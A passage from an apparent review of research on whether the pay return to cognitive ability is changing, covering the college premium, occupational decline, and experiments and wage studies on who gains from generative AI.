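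Data on pay and degrees alone can't show whether the college premium rose because the ability gap between graduates and other workers widened or because the return to ability increased. If each standard deviation (SD) of ability adds 15 log points to pay and the average ability gap grows from 0.3 to 0.9 SDs, the premium rises by 9 log points, though employers pay no more than before for either ability or a degree. If the gap instead stays at 0.9 SDs and the return to ability rises from 15 to 20 log points per SD, the premium rises by 4.5 log points.

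Hendricks and Schoellman fitted a model of who goes to college to test scores and the NLSY79. They estimate that differences in ability account for half of the college wage premium among men born in 1960. That premium was 15 percentage points higher than for men born in 1910, and the growing ability gap explains about 14 of those points.

The growing test-score gap between college-goers and other high school graduates explains the long-run college premium better than it explains the 1980s. The gap had stopped growing by the 1940s cohorts, so it can't easily explain why the premium rose so sharply among young workers born around 1960. Goldin and Katz found that by 2005 the premium was back at its 1915 level. If college-goers in 1915 scored only slightly better than other high school graduates, the premium then can't have owed much to ability.

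#### The dispute over unobserved ability

Economists also looked for a reward for ability among people with the same education. Chinhui Juhn, Kevin Murphy and Brooks Pierce found in 1993 that much of the growth in American men's wage inequality since the 1960s was among men with equal schooling and experience. They interpreted this as a rising price for skills that the data did not record. This inequality began to grow around 1970, when the college premium was falling, so employers seemed to be paying more for something other than degrees.

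If graduates have more of this unrecorded skill, a rise in its price will push up the college premium too. Kenneth Chay and David Lee tested this in 2000. They reasoned that when the price of a skill rises, pay should spread out most in the groups whose members differ most in that skill. Comparing groups by age, education and race, they found that the price rose in the 1980s, but that this could explain at most 30 to 40% of the growth in the college premium. In 2001, Christopher Taber modelled how young men in the NLSY79 decided whether to go to college, and found instead that rising demand for unobserved ability could explain a major part of the premium's growth. According to Hendricks and Schoellman, researchers have not reached a consensus.

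In 2006, Lemieux questioned whether wage inequality among workers with similar education and experience had really risen much. Wages vary more among older and better educated workers than among young people who left school early, and the American workforce was becoming older and better educated. For example, suppose the variance of log pay is 0.15 among inexperienced workers and 0.30 among experienced ones. If the experienced share of the workforce grows from 30% to 50%, the average variance within groups rises from 0.195 to 0.225, even though the pay for each skill is unchanged. Lemieux found that such shifts in the workforce, together with errors in the survey that most researchers had used, produced much of the apparent growth in inequality within groups since the early 1970s. The rest occurred almost entirely in the 1980s.

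Goldin and Katz report that inequality among similar workers stopped growing after the mid-1980s in data on hourly pay, but continued to grow in data on the weekly pay of full-time workers. The two differ partly because well-paid people were working longer hours, and probably partly because the weekly data seem to capture bonuses better. The hourly figures match the surveys with test scores, in which the return to ability rose until the mid-1980s and showed no clear rise afterwards.

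### The test scores of workers in shrinking occupations

Sweden's conscription records include direct measures of ability. In *The Skill-Specific Impact of Past and Projected Occupational Decline*, Hensvik and Skans (2020) ranked 107 occupations by their established male workers' average results in the draft tests, taken at about 18. The overall ranking adds up four cognitive tests and four personality ratings by psychologists, so it is broader than IQ. They then checked which occupations gained and lost workers between 2001 and 2013.

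In the familiar pattern, the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations grew while those in the middle declined. Growth rose with skill, however, across the whole range. An occupation ten places higher in the skill ranking grew by about 2.6 percentage points more over the twelve years. The tendency is clear, but the ranking predicts growth only weakly, explaining about 7% of the differences between occupations.

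The two patterns are compatible because pay and skill don't match closely in the lower half of the labour market. Workers in the shrinking middle-paid jobs, such as metalworkers, machinery workers and office clerks, earned more than their test results would suggest, while those in growing low-paid jobs, such as customer service and personal care, earned less. Among low-paid occupations, those that ranked higher for skill than for pay grew by about 19 percentage points more than the rest.

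Hensvik and Skans suspect that some of the shrinking jobs had paid well because they were in firms that pay everyone more than other firms pay similar workers. Losing such jobs can raise the measured return to ability even if no employer has started to value intelligence more. For example, a machine fitter with below-average test scores might earn a good wage because his factory is profitable and shares its profits. If the factory automates and he takes a job at the going rate for people with his scores, pay will follow test scores more closely.

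The results for the separate tests are more mixed. With the other scores and pay held constant, occupations whose workers were strong in verbal and technical comprehension grew faster, as did those whose workers were sociable, responsible and independent. Occupations whose workers were strong in inductive reasoning shrank. This need not contradict Hermo and colleagues, who found that the pay return to reasoning had risen relative to vocabulary in Sweden, because an occupation can hire more people without paying them better. The result for reasoning also depends on comparing occupations that differ in reasoning but are alike on the other seven scores, and there can't be many of those. Among the most skilled occupations, for example, doctors come first in both verbal comprehension and inductive reasoning.

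### Who loses when an occupation declines

The decline of an occupation does not necessarily ruin its workers, since they may retire, retrain or move to something better. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed 877,324 Swedes who were 25 to 36 and in work in 1985, and totalled their earnings until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016, which avoids defining decline by the Swedish outcomes they wanted to explain. In 1985 about 13% of Swedish employees worked in these occupations, which included typists, telephone operators and welders.

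Edin and colleagues compared workers in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, county and earnings in 1985. Over 28 years, those in declining occupations earned about 5% less. The loss was about 2% when they were compared with workers in similar occupations and industries. Losses were similar whether or not the researchers could link the decline to a particular technology. By 2013, only 29% of the whole sample, including workers whose occupations had not declined, still worked in their 1985 occupation.

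People in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation did much worse than average, losing 8 to 11% of their earnings and spending about 63 more days unemployed than similar workers elsewhere. A simple theory of job choice predicts the reverse, because the best typists have the most to lose when typing jobs disappear, while the worst can become mediocre cashiers with little loss of pay. Edin and colleagues explain the result by the cost of changing occupations, which is higher for workers who would be bad at the next job because they take longer to find it.

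This resembles what Schultz called the ability to deal with disequilibria, but the study ranks people by their pay within an occupation, not by test score. A typist may have earned little because of a bad employer or a sick child. Edin and colleagues did have draft test results for some of the men, and used them to check that their comparisons were fair. Men in declining occupations had scored 0.2 to 0.25 SDs lower than other men on both cognitive and non-cognitive tests, but the difference nearly disappeared among men with similar schooling and earnings.

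Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much occupational decline added to the return to ability. If 13% of workers were in declining occupations, had scored 0.25 SDs below the rest and lost 5% of their earnings, then

0.13 × 0.87 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0014

so an extra SD of ability went with about 0.14% more pay because of the decline. The return to numeracy in Sweden is between 12 and 15%. Even if the losses were twice as large, the effect would be hard to see.

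The estimate leaves out some ways automation could matter more. It covers only people who already had the jobs, so it excludes a school leaver in 1995 who would once have become a typist but had to find other work. It also measures losses relative to workers in other occupations, so it misses anything that lowered pay for both groups. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have reduced the losses, although the same researchers found similarly modest average losses, with more uncertainty, in American data. Most of these occupations shrank gradually over decades, and Edin and colleagues warn that workers could lose more if the decline were faster or affected highly skilled occupations.

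### Broadband and technical careers

A public programme extended broadband across Norway, but its limited budget meant that access reached different places at different times, which created something close to an experiment. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used these differences in timing to estimate how broadband affected pay and productivity. Broadband made skilled workers more productive and improved their position in the labour market, and did the opposite for unskilled workers, probably because it helped skilled workers with abstract, non-routine tasks and replaced unskilled workers in routine ones.

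This is better evidence that technology caused a pay gap than any national trend, because schools, unions and minimum wages did not change each time a district got its cables. It addresses the third of the five claims in the first section for one technology and one country, if "skill" means education. It doesn't show whether the more intelligent of two graduates gained more.

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020) studied people whose work changes fastest, using nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly each occupation's required skills were changing. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it fades quickly. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, an earlier version of the paper, put the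 fall at more than 50% in the first ten years of work for applied technical degrees. The skills those graduates learned at college go out of date, and new graduates arrive with the latest ones.

In Deming and Noray's model, this reduces the advantage of quick learners, whereas the theory of Nelson and Phelps implies that it favours them. Suppose an able worker learns enough each year to add 10 units to annual output, a colleague learns enough to add 5, and each also produces 100 units a year that need no special knowledge. If nothing goes out of date, after ten years they produce 200 and 150 units a year, a lead of 33%. If a fifth of everything they know becomes useless each year, they produce about 145 and 122, a lead of 18%. The able worker still learns twice as fast, but the loss of old knowledge limits how far the advantage can build up.

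Able people would then do better in careers where knowledge stays useful for longer, and they seem to move into them. Deming and Noray found that high scorers were more likely than others to start in technical jobs and also more likely to leave them later. Nelson and Phelps's model leaves out the loss of old knowledge. Whether that loss outweighs the advantage of learning quickly probably varies between occupations. If people can leave a fast-changing occupation, pay within it is an unreliable guide to what its ablest entrants eventually earn. An able engineer who becomes a manager at 35, for example, is no longer counted in the pay figures for engineers.

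## Experiments on who gains from generative AI

Much else was changing while machines spread through workplaces, so their effect is hard to isolate in pay records. With generative AI, researchers can give the tool to some people at random, set everyone the same work and see who improves. In most of these experiments, weaker performers gain more than strong ones, which counts against Murray's forecast. But the experiments measure output on a task rather than pay, and very few measure cognitive ability.

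### People with more and less education

Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment outside firms because people who work for the same firm tend to be alike. Between September and November 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45, in two education groups. The less educated group had finished secondary school and completed less than half of any later degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

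Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report, answer three questions about what had gone wrong and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Afterwards everyone answered a few more questions about the same case without AI.

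An AI model graded the answers, giving two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. Such a grader might favour AI prose, but two economics students who marked a tenth of the answers by hand gave very similar scores.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score, access to AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Missed the root cause, no AI | 50.5% | 35.3% | 15.2 points |
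| Missed the root cause, access to AI | 15.9% | 11.9% | 4.0 points |
| Later questions, no AI on the task | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later questions, access to AI on the task | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

*Scores are in SDs, measured from the average of less educated participants without AI. Nobody had AI for the later questions.*

Access to AI closed about three quarters of the gap in task scores between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it. The estimate is imprecise, and the gap could plausibly have shrunk by anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.65 standard deviations.

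The gap between the two groups in missing the root cause narrowed less in relative terms than in percentage points. Without AI, less educated participants were 43% more likely than the more educated to miss it, and with AI they were still 34% more likely. AI eliminated about two thirds of the failures in both groups, so the gap in percentage points shrank mainly because failure became rare for everyone. The gap in overall scores might also have been slightly wider on a harder task, since 21% of the more educated participants with AI access got full or nearly full marks, compared with 13% of the less educated.

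Scores were only slightly more equal overall with AI. The standard errors that Cruces and colleagues report imply that the standard deviation of scores across both education groups was about 1.10 without AI and 1.04 with it. Education accounted for about 6% of the variance in scores without AI and less than 1% with it, but people with the same education differed almost as much with AI as without it. Part of the remaining spread arose because 16% of people with access to the AI assistant never used it for the task.

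#### What the chat logs showed

Less and more educated users both sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task's components. The share of components a user asked about was by far the best predictor of a good score. Someone who asked about every component scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than someone who asked about none. The gap between the two groups narrowed so much in large part because they asked for equally broad help.

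More educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions about how to reason, and 22% split the work into planned steps, compared with 14% of less educated users. They were also less likely to copy the AI's text in full (60% compared with 70%). Cruces and colleagues think these habits help to explain why some of the gap remained. The difference in copying is poor evidence for this, because people who copied everything scored slightly higher on average than people who copied part of the text, and about 0.75 standard deviations higher than people who paraphrased it. These are correlations, but there is no sign that reworking the AI's answer improved it.

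### Earlier studies of workers in similar jobs

In the first well-known experiment, from 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and reduced the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations. People who had done badly on an earlier task gained the most.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues then tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. When tasks suited the AI, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster. Quality rose by about 43% among consultants whose initial performance was in the lower half and 17% among those in the upper half. On another task, which the researchers chose because the AI tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

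Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a company that gradually gave its 5,172 customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies in their everyday work. They compared agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among new or less skilled agents. The best and most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

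The assistant's suggestions drew on patterns in successful agents' conversations, so new agents received advice they would otherwise have learned on the job. The result is therefore better evidence about experience than about intelligence. A very intelligent agent in her first week is still a novice and could have gained as much as anyone. The same limitation applies to three trials by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, in which a coding assistant helped 4,867 software developers complete 26% more tasks and the less experienced gained more.

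#### How chance can imitate levelling

People who do badly on a first test were partly unlucky, so they tend to do better on the next one whatever tools they have. This is called regression to the mean. If 60% of the variance in scores reflects lasting skill, a group that scores 1 SD below average on the first test will score about 0.6 SD below average on the second, an apparent gain of 0.4 SD. A group that starts 1 SD above average will seem to get worse by the same amount.

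Comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't removes the problem, because the control group drifts towards the average in the same way. The consulting study's figures of 43% and 17% come from comparing consultants with their own earlier scores, so regression to the mean may explain some of the gap between them. It may also have affected a study of children's storytelling, *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026). With AI, weaker writers improved and the top third got worse, but the researchers acknowledge that they would need a separate earlier test to rule out regression. Cruces and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping people by education instead of by an earlier score.

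Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data on 227 radiologists who examined chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. To estimate a radiologist's gain on one patient, Martin measured that radiologist's ability using only other patients. Radiologists who were 1 SD less accurate gained about 0.34 percentage points more from AI, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The average gain was only 0.52 points, because the radiologists were already right 90% of the time. The extra benefit to weaker radiologists was much less striking than the one among the customer-support agents.

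### Studies in which stronger users gained more

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. On average it had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly did worse. A customer-support agent can send a suggested reply within seconds, but an entrepreneur who asks how to attract more customers may get ten ideas and has to decide which suits the business, much as the doctor in the earlier example has to rule out most of the diagnoses on a list.

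Antonio Roldan found that AI helped higher-ability debaters more than lower-ability ones at a university debating competition. Debaters have to pick arguments that will hold up against an opponent's reply, so the AI's output was more useful to people who could judge it.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of about 200,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of American developers' functions (small units of code) in the programming language Python. Newcomers to the site used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced developers. The researchers also compared the same developers at different times and estimated that using AI for 30% of one's code was associated with 2.4% more contributions.

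Newcomers used more AI-written code than experienced programmers, so they would have gained more if it had helped everybody equally. But Cruces and colleagues report that in the version of the study *Science* published in 2026, which covers more than 160,000 developers, the gains went mainly to experienced programmers, with little evidence of benefit for beginners. This was not an experiment, so the gains may partly reflect other changes, such as a developer starting an ambitious project in the same months as he uses more AI. The number of contributions is also a poor measure of code quality.

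Cruces and colleagues also count a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT among the contrary results. But they describe the gap between experienced and inexperienced developers as widening after the ban, so access to ChatGPT had presumably narrowed it.

Differences between tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sorted experiments by how much knowledge the task needed, how clear its goal was, how much its parts depended on each other and how much context mattered. Beginners tended to gain more on simple tasks, while results on complex ones were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so a count of studies overstates how often AI narrows gaps in professional work.

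### Skill at using AI

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested whether skill at getting help from AI, as distinct from skill at the job itself, determines who gains from it. They asked 179 students, mostly engineers at Texas A&M University, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except a language model.

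In the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group earned 56% of the points and the other students earned 48%. Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, and prior knowledge of the subject made no clear difference either. Students who were good at writing requests and checking the answers gained more. Beginners with this skill benefited most, while those without it benefited much less.

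The result is suggestive, but the study has several weaknesses. Engineering students at one university have fairly similar abilities, so the effect of ability would be hard to detect in a sample this small. The paper is inconsistent about whether the students rated their own skill at using AI or the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group that had it. Because the exam was about language models, students who used them well may also have found the subject easier.

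Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners a list of topics to study in order. They averaged 45%, against 38% for other beginners with ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out. The list helped students who were poor at using AI the most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The evidence for the list's effect is weak by the usual statistical standard, but if it holds up, employers could make skill at using AI matter less by giving workers a page of instructions.

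Knowing how far to trust one's own judgement may be part of using AI well. In Martin's data, radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy 1 SD better gained about 0.49 percentage points more from AI than equally accurate colleagues, a difference nearly as large as the average gain. A radiologist who is too sure of herself will overrule the AI when it is right, while one who is too unsure may follow it when it is wrong.

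AI may also make it harder for people to judge their own work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used AI on logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

### The shortage of reasoning tests

To test Murray's claim directly, researchers would have to give people a reasoning test, let a random half of them use AI on a different task, and see whether high scorers gained by a larger or smaller percentage than low scorers. Very few experiments have a design close to this. Cruces and colleagues instead sorted people by education, Brynjolfsson and colleagues by experience and past results, and Daniotti and colleagues by time on GitHub.

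The experiment closest to this question is reported in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025). In it, 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without AI, and the researchers estimated each person's ability from the results. Access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with lower ability gained most, but people with higher ability still did best with AI. This is good evidence that AI can narrow differences in reasoning performance while people are using it. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would differ as much in office work, where problems are rarely so clearly defined.

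Riedl and Weidmann also found that the ability to work well with AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People with better *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and think, did better with AI but no better without it. If employers start paying for the ability to work well with AI, the people who gain won't always be those with the highest IQs. The two abilities may still overlap, since skill at using AI had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the first exam in Anand and Idan's study.

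A small experiment, *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), used standardised cognitive tests only to see whether working with AI improved people's scores. AI helped them do better on several of the tasks but did not change their test scores.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested AI on a broad sample of working-age people in Britain. According to Cruces and colleagues, education made no difference to how well the British participants did without AI, so AI had no education gap to close. An experiment can show AI narrowing a gap only if people of different education or ability perform unequally well on the task without it.

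### People with AI compared with AI alone

Most experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. Some add a third group, in which the AI works alone, to test whether the person contributes anything. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine studies of both kinds. By 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (SDs) on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 SDs worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. This comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because picking the better of two averages tends to favour whichever got lucky, but with 50 results in each group, luck would account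 for less than 0.1 SDs.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments and found that AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were. This suggests that a given AI will help a weak worker more than a strong one, although the study did not compare individuals. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which leaves people more room to use their strengths.

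The individual studies differ so much that neither average is a reliable guide to a particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the AI systems tested are old by current standards. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, based mostly on systems from before generative AI, gave similar figures of 0.64 and −0.23.

When AI alone does better than a person with AI, people are making its answers worse, and an employer has little reason to pay more for an able person who also makes them worse. Ability would still be worth paying for if able people were better at recognising when to leave the AI's answer alone.

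### Performance after AI is removed

AI could narrow differences in people's current work while widening differences in what they can do without it. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, people who had used AI on an earlier task did no worse than others on later questions. Less educated people who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations (SDs) higher than those who had not. Less educated people still scored lower than more educated people, by 0.200 SDs among those who had used AI and 0.300 SDs among those who had not, but the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance.

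People improved only on the question that asked them to restate the root cause of the problem, which the AI might have found for them minutes earlier. They did no better on the multiple-choice questions about the figure and facts in the report, so they seem more likely to have remembered an answer than learned how to find one.

Effort made a larger difference. People who asked the AI for a lot of help and spent longer than average on the task scored 0.73 SDs on the later questions. Those who asked for as much help but finished quickly scored only 0.07 SDs, although their original answers were just as good. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may already have been more conscientious. Still, this resembles the split Bruenig expected between people who use AI as a tutor and people who let it think for them.

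Other experiments found that using AI harmed later performance. In Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions. Some could ask GPT-5 for answers to the first twelve problems, then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had help.

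Professionals can lose out too. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, reading code and finding errors. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews trials including one with 839 Turkish secondary-school students. Those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than those who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

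An employer who sees only AI-assisted work may misjudge what a person knows. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested players of a board game with 64 discs. Players with AI advice finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without it, but the advantage almost vanished in later games without AI. The players who did best with AI tended to do worse alone, with a correlation of about −0.3. Those who often explained their thinking to the AI were an exception, and in the later games they outscored players who had never had AI advice by 1.8 discs.

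*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar problem with logic puzzles. People who used AI later did worse on their own than their earlier results suggested, while those who hadn't asked for help did slightly better than theirs suggested. If this is common, Chen and Meng's prediction that employers will rely more on degrees becomes more plausible. The averages in these studies don't show whether less able people lose more from relying on AI than able people do.

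### From a task to a pay packet

How much workers gain from better results depends on how their employer sets pay. Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to their rank among people with the same education and the same access to AI, so each education group received the same average bonus, even though AI raised the less educated group's scores by more than twice the original score gap between the education groups. Few employers pay this way, but many pay a fixed hourly wage, which also breaks the link between output and pay. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), AI did raise the earnings of consultants, data analysts and managers by $1.06 a minute, because they earned more for finishing sooner and for doing better work.

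If customer-support agents solve 15% more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. A novice might then lose her job even if she performs as well as a veteran. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* links Danish pay records to surveys of AI use and finds no effect on earnings, even among workers who report large gains from AI.

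Experiments also give everyone the same task, which workplaces seldom do. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes a law firm where junior lawyers draft memos while partners look after clients and plan strategy. If both drafted memos with AI, the junior lawyers might gain more. With their usual division of work, AI could take over the memos and barely change what the partners do. AI could also help well-paid analysts a lot and cleaners hardly at all, which would widen the gap between the two occupations even while it narrowed the gaps among analysts.

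People may also decline AI help that is available to them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the aid of AI recommendations. When they knew that an evaluator could see how often they followed the AI, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Their worry about being judged was reasonable, because when Almog later asked some of the workers to rate each other, they marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. A worker with a secure reputation may feel freer to use AI than a beginner who has to prove herself, in which case the two would gain unequally even with the same access.

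The largest gap in the evidence exists because AI has changed so quickly. Nearly all of these experiments tested a chat assistant that answered a person's questions, but current models also work as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found much smaller gains on tasks that required such steps than on others, but it dates from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

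With an AI agent, a person does less of the work and more of choosing the goal and judging the result. If mistakes are easy to spot, almost anyone can do this, and differences in ability will matter less than they did with chat assistants. If finding a flaw in a day's work takes as much understanding as doing the work, abler people could gain more. Benzell and Myers's model allows for such a reversal as AI improves. Employers might also need neither the more able nor the less able worker. Of the Argentine participants who used the assistant, 64% copied its text in full, and an employer with an agent could send the email directly to it.

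## Pay and jobs since generative AI arrived

Experiments measure what people can produce with AI, not what employers pay for that work. Economists can compare pay and hiring before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the wage surveys, payroll files and job adverts they use record education, age and occupation rather than tested ability. These sources can show how pay changed for groups that tend to score well, such as graduates, but not whether employers now pay more or less for ability itself.

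Most studies compare exposed occupations, where current AI can do or assist with many of the tasks, with less exposed ones. *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2025) reports that in the United States exposure is higher among better-paid workers, depending on how AI is used. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, found that occupations exposed through high-skill abilities paid well, while those exposed through routine tasks, such as clerical work, did not. An average for all exposed workers may therefore hide gains for some and losses for others.

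### The pay for schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) is the most detailed study of pay so far. It uses data from 2018 to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households. It ranks occupations by how far the abilities they require overlap with what AI can do, using an index built before ChatGPT. It then compares the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

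They were more interested in how much extra pay went with another year of schooling within an occupation than in whether lawyers' pay fell relative to waiters'.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Least exposed occupations | 1.7 | 1.7 |

*Extra hourly pay for one more year of schooling, in log points.*

After ChatGPT arrived, the return to a year of schooling in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.9. In exposed occupations, four more years of education was associated with about 35% more pay before ChatGPT and 32% more afterwards. The change is modest, but in the opposite direction to Murray's forecast.

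The return to experience, meaning the extra pay for one more year since leaving education, rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers, hardly changed at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five. A higher return to the early years means that beginners fall further behind people who already have those years of experience, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues' statement that the change favours less experienced workers is easy to misread. On these estimates, people in mid-career did best and beginners did worst. The yearly changes add up to a gain of about 2.8 log points on a complete beginner for someone with 18 years of experience, and about 1.6 for someone with 30 years.

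That is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which novices usually gained most from AI. Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain it by dividing knowledge into codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and judgement, which they pick up through practice. AI now supplies codified knowledge to everyone, which shrinks the percentage lead of those who learned more of it at school. If the two kinds complement each other, this wider access makes judgement more valuable, especially early in a career, when people acquire it fastest. Later in a career, some of what people know concerns routines that AI has made obsolete.

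The data fit this account but don't test it. Years of schooling are a crude measure of codified knowledge, and employers also take a degree as a sign of intelligence and persistence. If AI made intelligence matter less, the return to schooling would fall in the same way.

#### Earlier trends and capped wages

This comparison is convincing only if the two groups of occupations were not already diverging. For schooling they were not, since the differences in the years before the release were tiny. A joint test of them gives p = 0.90, meaning that chance alone would usually produce differences at least as large. The pandemic is an unlikely cause, because rerunning the analysis as if the shock had come in January 2020 showed no effect. Leaving out computing occupations, which had heavy layoffs at about the same time, reduced the fall only to 0.49.

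The late-career result is less certain (p = 0.06), and Levy Yeyati and colleagues give it less weight. The early-career rise was also much weaker when they used a different index of exposure, though the return to schooling still fell by 0.42.

Two other results are reasons for caution. The return to schooling also fell in the second-least exposed quarter of occupations relative to the least exposed, by about as much as in the main comparison, although neither quarter is much exposed to AI. The gap between these two quarters was already narrowing before ChatGPT, so this comparison fails the test that the main one passes, but it shows that such a fall can happen without AI. The timing is also odd, because the largest fall, of 0.91 log points, came in the first twelve months, when few firms can have reorganised their work around chatbots, and the fall did not deepen steadily as the technology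 improved.

The biggest problem is how the survey records high pay. Until 2023 it recorded nobody as earning more than $2,884.61 a week, or about $150,000 a year. From April 2023 the Census Bureau began replacing very high earnings with an average for top earners, recalculated each month. This affects 11.5% of workers in the most exposed occupations but only 0.7% in the least exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treated each capped wage as "at least this much" and assumed that the hidden part of the distribution follows a bell curve. When they treated the new averages as actual wages instead, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09. They consider that check too harsh because it gives every top earner in a given month the same wage, regardless of education. A fairer check, which applies the old cap to the whole period, gives a fall of 0.53.

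The treatment of top earners may also explain why a working paper by Absawy, which uses the same survey, found the education premium rising. In the new averages, well-educated workers appear to get a raise in 2023, but part of it comes from a change in how the survey treats top earners' pay.

Using a common cap resolves that objection, but it hides any changes in pay above $150,000. If AI raised the pay of a few brilliant engineers into the millions, as Rosen's superstar theory allows, the increase would not show up in this survey. The finding applies to typical graduates in exposed jobs.

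A rough calculation suggests how much this fall in the return to schooling could lower the return to ability. Test scores correlate at about 0.56 with education in Strenze's pooled studies. If the SD of schooling is 2.5 years, people who score one SD higher have about 1.4 more years of school on average. If each year of school adds 0.55 log points less to pay in exposed occupations, the return to one SD of ability there would fall by about 0.8 log points, from a starting level of perhaps 15 to 20. This leaves out any change in what employers pay for ability among people with equal schooling, which nobody has measured.

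### Beijing and Colombia

Advertised pay in Beijing seems to have fallen much more sharply. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 and sorted the city's neighbourhoods by how exposed their jobs were to generative AI in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, a neighbourhood one SD more exposed than another had advertised wages about 13% lower than the earlier pattern implied, or 14% after allowing for the government's crackdown on technology firms, the recovery from COVID-19 and the property slump. The gap was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

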